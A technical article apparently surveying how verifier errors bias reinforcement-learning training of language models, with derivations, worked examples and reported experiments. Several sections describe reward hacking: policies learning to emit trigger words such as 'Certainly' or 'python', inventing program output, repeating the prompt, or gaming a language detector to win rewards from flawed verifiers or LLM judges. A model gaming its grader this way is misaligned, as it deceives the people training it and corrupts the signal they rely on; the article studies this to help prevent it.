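$$\|\hat g - g^\star\| \le \mathbb{E}\left[|\hat{\mathcal V} - \mathcal V^\star|\;\|\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\|\right] \le G\,\mathbb{E}\left[|\hat{\mathcal V} - \mathcal V^\star|\right] = G\,\bar\epsilon$$

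The last step holds because the absolute difference is 1 on every disagreement and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a policy picks the right action with probability 0.9, and its only parameter is the log-odds of that action. The score is 0.1 for the right action and −0.9 for the wrong one, so $G = 0.9$, and the exact gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose also that the verifier rejects 10% of right actions and accepts 10% of wrong ones. It then accepts a right action in 81% of samples and a wrong one in 1%, which gives a gradient of 0.81 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.072. The magnitude of the bias is 0.018, compared with a bound of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

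The bound is loose here because it treats every error as if it occurred on the action with the longest score vector. False negatives make up 9% of the samples, but each changes the update by only 0.1. False positives make up 1%, and each changes it by 0.9. Each kind contributes 0.009. The table compares three verifiers that each misjudge 10% of this policy's actions.

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gradient | Size of bias |
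|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects some right actions | 0 | 11.1% | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| Errs at the same rate both ways | 10% | 10% | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The verifier that accepts everything reaches the bound $G\bar\epsilon$ because all its errors fall on the action whose score vector has the largest norm and push the gradient in the same direction. These errors reduce the gradient to zero. In a model with many parameters, errors on different actions usually push the gradient in different directions and partly cancel, which is another reason the bias can be well below the bound.

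Yuan and colleagues stress that the actual bias and final performance need not vary linearly with the error rate. The proof also leaves out clipping, normalisation and the shift in visited states that their training method causes. It covers only verdicts of 0 and 1, whereas their games also use a reward of −1 for illegal moves. If a verifier scored an illegal move as the best one, the reward would be off by 2 instead of at most 1, so the bound doubles with three reward levels.

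### Adding up the bias over many steps

In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues concluded that verifier errors cause no horizon-dependent amplification. Yet both versions remark that the bound may depend on the horizon when the objective is an unnormalised sum over steps. The two statements concern different objectives. The bound $G\bar\epsilon$ is for the average turn, and averaging over turns keeps it the same at any length. For a sum over $T$ steps with error rate $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, the same argument applies to each step in turn:

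$$\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mathcal V}_t-\mathcal V^\star_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]\right\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} G\,\epsilon_t = T\,G\,\bar\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error rate over the steps. At 10%, a 50-step task has a bound of $5G$ instead of $0.1G$. But the exact gradient can also grow with the number of steps. In the chain of independent steps at $p = 0.9$, the exact step-reward gradient over 50 steps is 4.5, and a verifier with a 10% rate of each kind of error gives a gradient of 3.6. The bias is a fifth of the exact gradient, the same fraction as for a single step.

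These bounds assume a discount of zero. With $\gamma = 1$, an error at step $k$ enters the update of every action through step $k$, so the bound grows to $G\bar\epsilon\,T(T+1)/2$ if the error rate is the same at every step. For 50 steps that is $127.5G$. The actual bias approaches this bound only if early actions influence how the verifier errs later, for example by leading to unusual states that it judges badly. A later error that does not depend on the earlier action adds only noise to that action's update.

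### Random errors shrink the gradient

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, call an error random if it is independent of the prompt and the response, given whether the response was right. With a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the verifier's average verdict on an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathcal V}\mid s,a] = \rho^+(1-\mathcal V^\star) + (1-\rho^-)\mathcal V^\star = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\mathcal V^\star$$

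The factor in front of $\mathcal V^\star$ is Youden's index, which the literature writes as $J$ (it has nothing to do with the objective $J(\theta)$). Multiplying by the score and averaging gives

$$\hat g = \rho^+\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] + J\,g^\star = J\,g^\star$$

The first term vanishes because the score averages to zero. Random errors therefore multiply the gradient by $J$, which leaves its direction unchanged when $J$ is positive. In the two-action example, $J$ is 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, as before. The verifier that accepts everything has $J = 0$, so the gradient is zero. If $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts wrong actions more often than right ones, and the update points in the opposite direction.

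A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter gradient but not for its noise. With a baseline equal to the average reward and error rates of 10% in both directions, the two-action policy needs about 22% more samples for an equally reliable update. With error rates of 40% in both directions, where $J$ is 0.2, it needs about ten times as many.

The constant $\rho^+$ drops out only if the policy can't change the number of steps that earn it. Suppose the trainer adds up rewards with $\gamma = 1$ and the policy decides when to stop. At a false-positive rate of 10%, ten extra wrong steps earn an expected total reward of 1, where an exact verifier would give 0.

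### Error rates that vary

Real verifiers make more mistakes on some problems than on others. If the rates depend on the state but not on the action, the argument above holds within each state, with its own index $J(s)$. With $P_\theta(s)$ again for the probability of a right action, the gradient becomes

$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}_s\left[J(s)\,\nabla P_\theta(s)\right]$$

States that the verifier judges well get more weight in the gradient than states it judges badly, and verifier accuracy can vary widely. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests flagged 82–91% of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged 9–13% of the wrong ones. Since $J$ equals the share of wrong answers flagged minus the false-negative rate, the olympiad problems would keep at most 13% of their exact gradient.

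Reweighting can reverse an update even if $J(s)$ is positive everywhere. Suppose algebra and geometry problems are equally common and share one parameter. Its exact gradient is +0.04 on algebra and −0.06 on geometry, which average to −0.01, so training should lower the parameter. If $J(s)$ is 0.9 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry, the average becomes (0.036 − 0.018)/2 = +0.009, and training raises the parameter instead.

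When the verifier's error rates depend on the action, the gradient's direction can change even within a single state. Suppose a policy with one logit per action chooses between a right action, an obvious mistake and a plausible mistake. The gradient on each logit is the action's probability times the difference between that action's average reward and the policy's.

| Action | Probability | Chance that the verifier accepts it | Exact gradient | Actual gradient | Exact gradient times $J$ |
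|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.250 | +0.130 | +0.130 |
| Obvious mistake | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.200 | −0.176 | −0.104 |
| Plausible mistake | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.050 | +0.046 | −0.026 |

The false-positive rate averaged over both mistakes is 28%, and the false-negative rate is 20%, so $J = 1 - 0.28 - 0.20 = 0.52$. The right action gains exactly as much as $J$ predicts. The plausible mistake also gains, despite this seemingly safe value of $J$, because the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the right action. A trainer can't detect this from an average error rate, however precisely they measure it.

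### A noisy step reward against an exact outcome reward

A trainer may have to choose between an unreliable judge of steps and a reliable check of the final result. In the chain of independent steps, random errors reduce the average step-reward update to $J\,T\,p(1-p)$, while an exact outcome reward gives $T\,p^T(1-p)$. Dividing both by $T\,p(1-p)$ shows that the step update is larger when

$$J > p^{T-1}$$

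At $p = 0.9$, this requires $J$ above 0.39 for 10 steps but only 0.0057 for 50, so even a verifier barely better than chance produces the larger update on a long chain.

That comparison makes the verifier look better than it is because it ignores noise. With 50 steps and $J = 0.01$ (both error rates at 49.5%), the average update is 0.045, compared with 0.026 for the outcome reward. But it takes about 550 trajectories with step rewards, and about 190 with the outcome reward, before the average update is as large as its standard deviation. $J$ has to be about 0.017, three times the threshold in the formula, for the step rewards to need as few trajectories as the outcome reward.

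The larger update may also point in a worse direction. The chain can't show this because it has only one parameter, so every update that raises $p$ points the same way. In a two-step task where each step has its own parameter, the policy might get the steps right with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. Each component of the gradient of success is then the chance of success, 0.05, times one minus that step's own probability, which gives (0.045, 0.025). This gradient puts more weight on the weaker step, which is the bottleneck. Exact step rewards instead give $p(1-p)$ for each step, or (0.09, 0.25), and put more weight on the step whose outcome is more uncertain.

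Both components of the step gradient have the right sign, and it is about five times as long as the gradient of success, but the angle between the two is 41 degrees. Random verifier errors at the same rate on both steps would shorten the step gradient without changing the angle. If the verifier is worse at judging the weaker step, with $J = 0.3$ there and $J = 0.9$ on the other, the angle grows to 54 degrees.

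When the criterion is wrong, verifier noise makes the gradient smaller but leaves it pointing in the wrong direction. In the proof task where restating a line was always safe, a correctness check with $J = 0.8$ still discourages useful steps. The gradient is −0.04, compared with −0.05 for an error-free check.

### What group normalisation adds

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\rho^+$, and then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the noisy reward is 1 with probability $\mu = \rho^+ + Jp$. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the gradient of GRPO's objective, leaving aside any penalty for moving away from the starting model, is the exact one multiplied by

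$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect from the advantages. The average advantage of a good response exceeds that of a bad one by $J/\tilde\sigma$, compared with $1/\sigma$ under an exact verifier. The table gives $\alpha$ for three verifiers, each with $J = 0.8$.

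| Policy's success rate | Both error rates 10% | 20% false positives only | 20% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Without the division by the standard deviation, every entry would be 0.80. Verifier errors keep the standard deviation from getting small on prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, which removes much of the extra weight that GRPO normally gives those prompts. With 10% errors in both directions and a success rate of 1%, the update is only 26% of its exact size. False positives cause more of this reduction on hard prompts, and false negatives cause more of it on easy ones.

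These formulas describe average rewards, but verifier errors also affect individual updates from small groups. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, an exact verifier gives no update. A verifier with a 10% false-positive rate has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of them. If it accepts only one, normalisation amplifies that response as if it were a rare success. Random errors are equally likely to favour any of the eight, so these updates average out to zero, but they add a lot of noise on prompts where real successes are rare.

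Yuan and colleagues normalise differently in their games. They subtract the average reward of the four actions sampled in the same state, then divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Errors still change that divisor, but by the same factor for every state, so the effect is much like changing the learning rate.

### Corrections that use estimated error rates

If a trainer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the exact reward on average. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from supervised learning with noisy labels:

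$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the verdict, 0 or 1. With both error rates at 10%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. This is called a backward correction. The two corrected rewards differ by $1/J$, so at $J = 0.1$ a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10.

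*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. One such weighting gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected ones $-(1-\rho^-)$. The average weight is then zero for a right response and $-J$ for a wrong one, so the average update is $J g^\star$, and the calculation doesn't divide by a small number. This correction suits checkers whose errors are mostly rejections of right answers, like the one in the paper's example that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3.

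In a plain policy gradient, neither weighting can change the direction of the average update, because each is just the original verdict rescaled or shifted by a constant. Random errors don't change that direction either, so it needs no correction. The weightings' benefit must come from the scale of the update, its variance or their interaction with normalisation.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the backward correction entirely, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out, because standardising a group removes any rescaling or shift. They therefore replace the divisor with $\sqrt Z$, an estimate of the standard deviation that the exact rewards would have had:

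$$Z = \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat r) - \frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-) + (1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average corrected reward. The subtracted term is the variance that comes from the verifier's errors. With $p = 0.9$ and both rates at 10%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.231 and the errors account for 0.141, which leaves 0.09, the exact value of $p(1-p)$. In a small group the estimate can be negative, so the algorithm replaces it with a small positive number.

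Most of the experiments use Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division. The experiments train small models on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with correct verdicts flipped at known rates. The table shows selected accuracies.

| Model and problems | False positives / negatives | Exact reward | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
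| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in all these cases, but much of the loss usually remained. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean cancels the shift by $\rho^+$, so the correction only divides every advantage by $J$. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all prompts, so $J$ is the same everywhere, and the correction mainly gives the reward more weight against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A trainer could do the same by weakening the penalty and raising the learning rate. This may also be why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on exact rewards, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to regularisation.

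With real reward models as verifiers, the gains in Dr. GRPO on GSM8K ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points. On code, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The GRPO results are harder to interpret. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the backward correction alone and 79.1% with both the backward correction and the new divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra implies that the backward correction alone changes nothing in GRPO, so the first two runs should have used essentially the same updates. They take the drop to 72.8% as confirmation that both parts are necessary, but the 3.7-point difference is more plausibly ordinary variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.6 points that the full correction gained.

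### When the estimated rates are wrong

To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and turned half of the correct answers into wrong ones by changing numbers or adding bugs. A policy's own mistakes can be more convincing than these, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

If the errors are random, a wrong estimate $\hat J$ does limited harm as long as its sign is right. It multiplies the Dr. GRPO update by $J/\hat J$ instead of restoring it exactly, so an estimate of 0.1 when the truth is 0.2 doubles the update. An estimate with the wrong sign is more dangerous because it reverses every update. With 747 right and 747 wrong answers, $\hat J$ is guaranteed to be within about 0.108 of $J$ with 95% confidence. That is adequate for the two mathematics reward models, whose estimated indices are 0.46 and 0.59, but for a verifier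 with $J = 0.1$ it doesn't rule out an estimate with the wrong sign. The number of examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as $1/J^2$. To keep the error to at most 10%, the bound requires about 1,400 answers of each kind at $J = 0.8$ and 88,000 at $J = 0.1$.

Estimating the average error rates cannot correct errors that depend on the state or the action. Dividing every advantage by the same number still gives too little weight to a state that the verifier judges badly. In the example with the plausible mistake, dividing by the true $J$ of 0.52 raises the mistake's gradient from +0.046 to +0.088, so the policy adopts the mistake faster.

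Experimental results fit this pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction of Cai and colleagues scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

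The correction failed when the answer key itself contained mistakes that the model also tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that existing improvements to the algorithm did about as well as basic GRPO on truly wrong labels, and that training on such labels left models 8–10% worse than training on clean data. They also showed that many of the supposedly wrong labels in earlier studies, which had reported little harm, were right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed in these tests even with the true error rates.

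A wrong answer key almost completely violates the assumption that errors are random. The verifier rejects every right answer to that question and accepts one particular wrong answer, often one that the model already tends to give. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

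## How verifier errors play out over repeated updates

The verifier's error rate depends on the policy as well as the verifier, because it counts mistakes on the actions the policy takes. Yuan and colleagues proved their bound for the gradient at a single point in training. After an update, the policy takes different actions, so the error rate can change even if the verifier doesn't.

### A rare mistake that the verifier always accepts

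Suppose a policy has three actions in some state. The verifier accepts the right action 90% of the time. It always accepts one of the wrong actions, the loophole, and never accepts the other. At first, the policy chooses the right action 30% of the time, the loophole 1% and the other wrong action 69%.

Each update multiplies an action's probability by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is the chance that the verifier accepts the action, and then rescales the three probabilities so that they sum to one. Rad and colleagues derive this rule for training that penalises large moves away from the current policy. After $n$ updates the probabilities are in the proportions

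$$0.3\,e^{0.09n} \;:\; 0.01\,e^{0.1n} \;:\; 0.69$$

| Updates | Right action | Loophole | Other mistake | Average reward | Verifier error rate | Youden's index $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 0.28 | 4% | 0.89 |
| 64 | 93.4% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.00 |
| 200 | 80.2% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.92 | 28% | −0.10 |
| 340 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.95 | 55% | −0.10 |
| 700 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 98% | −0.10 |

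In the first update, the right action gains 1.9 percentage points of probability and the loophole gains 0.07, both taken from the other mistake. Once the other mistake has almost gone, the loophole gains probability mainly from the right action, because the verifier accepts the loophole slightly more often. The ratio of the loophole's probability to the right action's starts at 1 to 30 and grows by 1% per update, so the two are equally likely after $\ln(30)/0.01 = 340$ updates.

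The average reward rises throughout training, so a trainer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong. An audit before training would also look fine, because it would show a 4% error rate, with the verifier mostly erring by rejecting the right action.

Youden's index does track what is happening, provided the trainer keeps measuring it. With $p$ for the probability of the right action and $\rho^+$ for the current false-positive rate, the right action's acceptance rate exceeds the policy's average by

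$$0.9 - \left[0.9\,p + \rho^+(1-p)\right] = (1-p)(0.9-\rho^+) = (1-p)J$$

The right action gains probability while $J$ is positive. As the harmless mistake disappears, the loophole makes up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and $\rho^+$ rises from 1.4% towards 100%. Accuracy peaks at about update 64, when $J$ reaches zero.

Making the loophole rarer delays it less than one might expect. If it started at 0.01% instead of 1%, it would draw level with the right action after about 800 updates. Real training favors the right action more than this rule does, because a policy learns nothing from a loophole it never samples and an ordinary gradient on the logits makes rare actions grow more slowly. If the verifier accepted the right action every time, the ratio of the loophole to the right action would stay at 1 to 30, and the policy would end up choosing the right action 97% of the time.

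### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues work out the dynamics of GRPO for random errors. Let $b$ be the probability of a wrong response, and $\tilde\sigma$ again the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Multiplying the advantage gap between right and wrong responses, $J/\tilde\sigma$, by $b(1-b)$ gives the average change in the log-odds, and multiplying by $b(1-b)$ again converts that into a change in probability:

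$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. Wrong responses die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J = 0$ the policy only drifts with the sampling noise. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of verifier noise when $J$ is positive as "rate, not fate", because the noise slows training but doesn't change the eventual outcome.

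A penalty for moving away from the starting model changes this conclusion. The policy then settles where the reward gradient balances the penalty gradient, and a smaller $J$ weakens the reward gradient. Noise therefore lowers the final accuracy, and longer training does not restore it.

The theory was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with test results flipped at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates and no penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

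| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts, although the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly complete for a verifier that is only slightly misleading. Rad and colleagues suggest that the effective $J$ may have been lower because responses that exceeded the token limit got a reward of zero whether or not they were on track. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unclear whether noisy runs would eventually catch up with clean ones.

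False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the end of training, but the formula implies the opposite, because the share of wrong responses shrinks as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives and only as $1/t$ when there are some. These runs also never got near the end of training, since they solved at most 21% of problems. The start of training explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\tilde\sigma$ is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only, so the first updates are more than twice as large in the first case.

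### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn to exploit random verifier errors, because no property of a response makes them more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares them with systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the response. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the responses that trigger it often enough for training to reinforce those responses.

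The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, which an exact verifier can check. Two models were trained for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO, after mistakes were built into the verifier. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems, as judged by the exact verifier.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
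| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning, though the OLMo model still finished 13.5 points short when the verifier rejected half its right answers. Learning plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. The verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about update 50. After that, almost every response in a group earned the same reward, so the advantages vanished.

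When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote something resembling a Python program and then invented the program's output. The verifier still accepted every right answer, so using the loophole earned no more than a correct answer did. But the model's attempts at a correct answer succeeded only about 20% of the time at the start, so the loophole earned much more on average than trying to solve the problem.

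The results of making the loophole less reliable fit this explanation. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, the collapse was no longer complete, and one model began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the loophole, probably because honest attempts soon succeeded more often than it did.

To predict which triggers would cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an exact verifier would give to responses containing it. A negative value means those responses are worse than average. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases and reported four in detail.

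| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases "let me verify" and "reason step by" have nearly the same conditional advantage, but only "reason step by", the more frequent one, took over. It comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without ever answering. Rewards for right answers eliminated "let me verify" before it could spread. These are single runs, so the boundary between spreading and dying out is uncertain, but the main differences between trigger phrases held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

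Error rates measured before training did not always predict which verifier would train the better model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses and changed it to accept them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The changed verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, yet it led to worse models, probably because the errors it rewarded were all in the same direction.

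Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that had ruined the other two models didn't harm it. But it did worse than the others with some of the near-miss verifiers, apparently because it could already produce answers that were close but wrong.

A policy can learn to avoid false negatives. In an extreme test on arithmetic problems, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model learned to repeat certain English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

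When one update in ten used an exact verifier, training was delayed instead of plateauing. Preventing the "python" collapse required an exact check on every second update. Even then, the trigger persisted in most cases because the model learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found little harm from moderate noise, while Zhu and Kang (2026) found that noisy data is destructive. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no effect from errors that repeat every time. Most of the disagreement can be explained by how often each verifier accepts the right answer and how often it accepts the wrong ones that compete with it.

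Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. They sampled 16 responses per problem and, with a set probability, inverted the test results of the entire group. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within one point of the score without noise, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible. With 30% inverted, the average was two points lower than without noise. With 40% inverted, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.82.

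Inverting the rewards of a whole group is an unusually mild error because it changes the sign of every advantage but not the size. If it happens a fifth of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the original. The inversions were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so no wrong program was rewarded consistently. Flipping individual responses or tests at the same rate did more damage. At 10%, the best score was 3.6 to 4.6 points lower than without noise, compared with about one point for whole groups, although most of those settings had only two runs.

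The errors that Zhu and Kang introduced never average out. They used a model's wrong answers as the answer key, so $J$ cannot be positive on a mislabelled question, even though the average $J$ across all questions is still close to 0.9 when a tenth of them are mislabelled.

Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. Given several attempts at each problem, the model also solved fewer problems after training on wrong labels than before training. Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to the model being rewarded for mistakes it already tended to make. Random numbers used as labels did even more damage, leaving the model less accurate than before training.

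Human errors had a similar effect. Of 600 database questions from a widely used training set, 372 had a wrong or flawed reference query, and training on the original labels gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on corrected ones.

Zhang studied a natural source of false positives, the three or so tests that come with each problem in a popular Python set. An extension of the set adds about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with the same problems, random seeds and number of updates. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. In a detailed audit, just under half of these programs were actually wrong, and most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs.

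The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected ability. On problems outside the training set, models trained on the extra tests scored 0.2 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. The share of false positives among rewarded programs changed little, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late.

The three-action example predicts that the loophole's share will stay flat when the verifier accepts both the right action and the loophole every time. A weak test suite does roughly that, since it passes nearly all correct programs and some wrong ones. The policy therefore keeps its initial mixture of correct programs and wrong ones that pass. Zhang found the same characteristic errors in samples from the untrained models, which supports this reading.

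| Study | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of competing wrong answers | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 20% of groups inverted | 80% | 20% | Under 1 point |
| Zhang, weak test suites | Nearly always | Always, for some programs | 0.2 points |
| Zhu and Kang, 10% of labels wrong | Never, on those questions | Always, for one answer | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang, all labels wrong | Never | Always, for one answer | 9.8 points |

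Zhang's result is less reassuring than the small gap suggests, because the models improved by only two to three points on held-out problems from the same set, which left little improvement for verifier errors to reduce. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 updates. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, so only wrong code received positive advantage. The effect of these errors might grow over a longer run or with a stronger model.

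Training design explains some of the remaining differences. El Mansouri and colleagues saw losses of up to 30.7 points from purely random errors, but they trained for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without the usual clipping of large updates. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring the clipping recovered about six points. The penalty matters because, as Rad and colleagues explain, it turns slower learning into lower final performance.

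Some results still do not fit the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on competition mathematics with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### How often real verifiers err

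Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates from other papers:

| Verifier | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker on competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
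| AceMath-7B reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The reward model is an exception to the pattern. The share of correct answers that rule checkers accept also varies a lot with their settings. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the reference but written differently. On general science questions, rule checkers recognised only 35–58% of correct answers.

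Unit tests usually err by accepting wrong code. On a set of software-repair tasks, an attacker making repeated attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled. Tests written by a language model had the opposite problem, as 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

In training, a judge's average false-positive rate matters less than the highest rate the policy can induce. Single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" raised the false-positive rate of one 70-billion-parameter judge to 80.6% on average, compared with 6.0% for a stronger reasoning model in the same study. A policy trained against a susceptible judge learned to exploit this weakness on its own, and 94% of its outputs became that opening phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

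Judges can also miss a larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That comparison used fixed models, so it shows what could happen during training but doesn't measure it.

Plesner and colleagues trained a model against judges that predicted whether code would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.70, then fell to 0.65 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The model seems to have exploited the smaller judge, but Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge and did not identify a specific trick.

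Benchmarks of step-level verification set the harder task of finding the first wrong step in a solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that this remains difficult even for strong process reward models. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult, open-ended mathematics, GPT-5 performed best among the models available at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close at labelling each step right or wrong, but both it and the large open models lagged at finding the first error. Stronger models did better when they labelled every step and took the first one marked wrong, but this procedure could worsen weaker models' results.

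*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes two ways a verifier can fail on a flawed solution. It can accept every step, or it can mark the wrong step as the first error. If the first error is at step 5, a verifier that marks step 3 penalises a correct step, while one that marks step 7 rewards the error at step 5.

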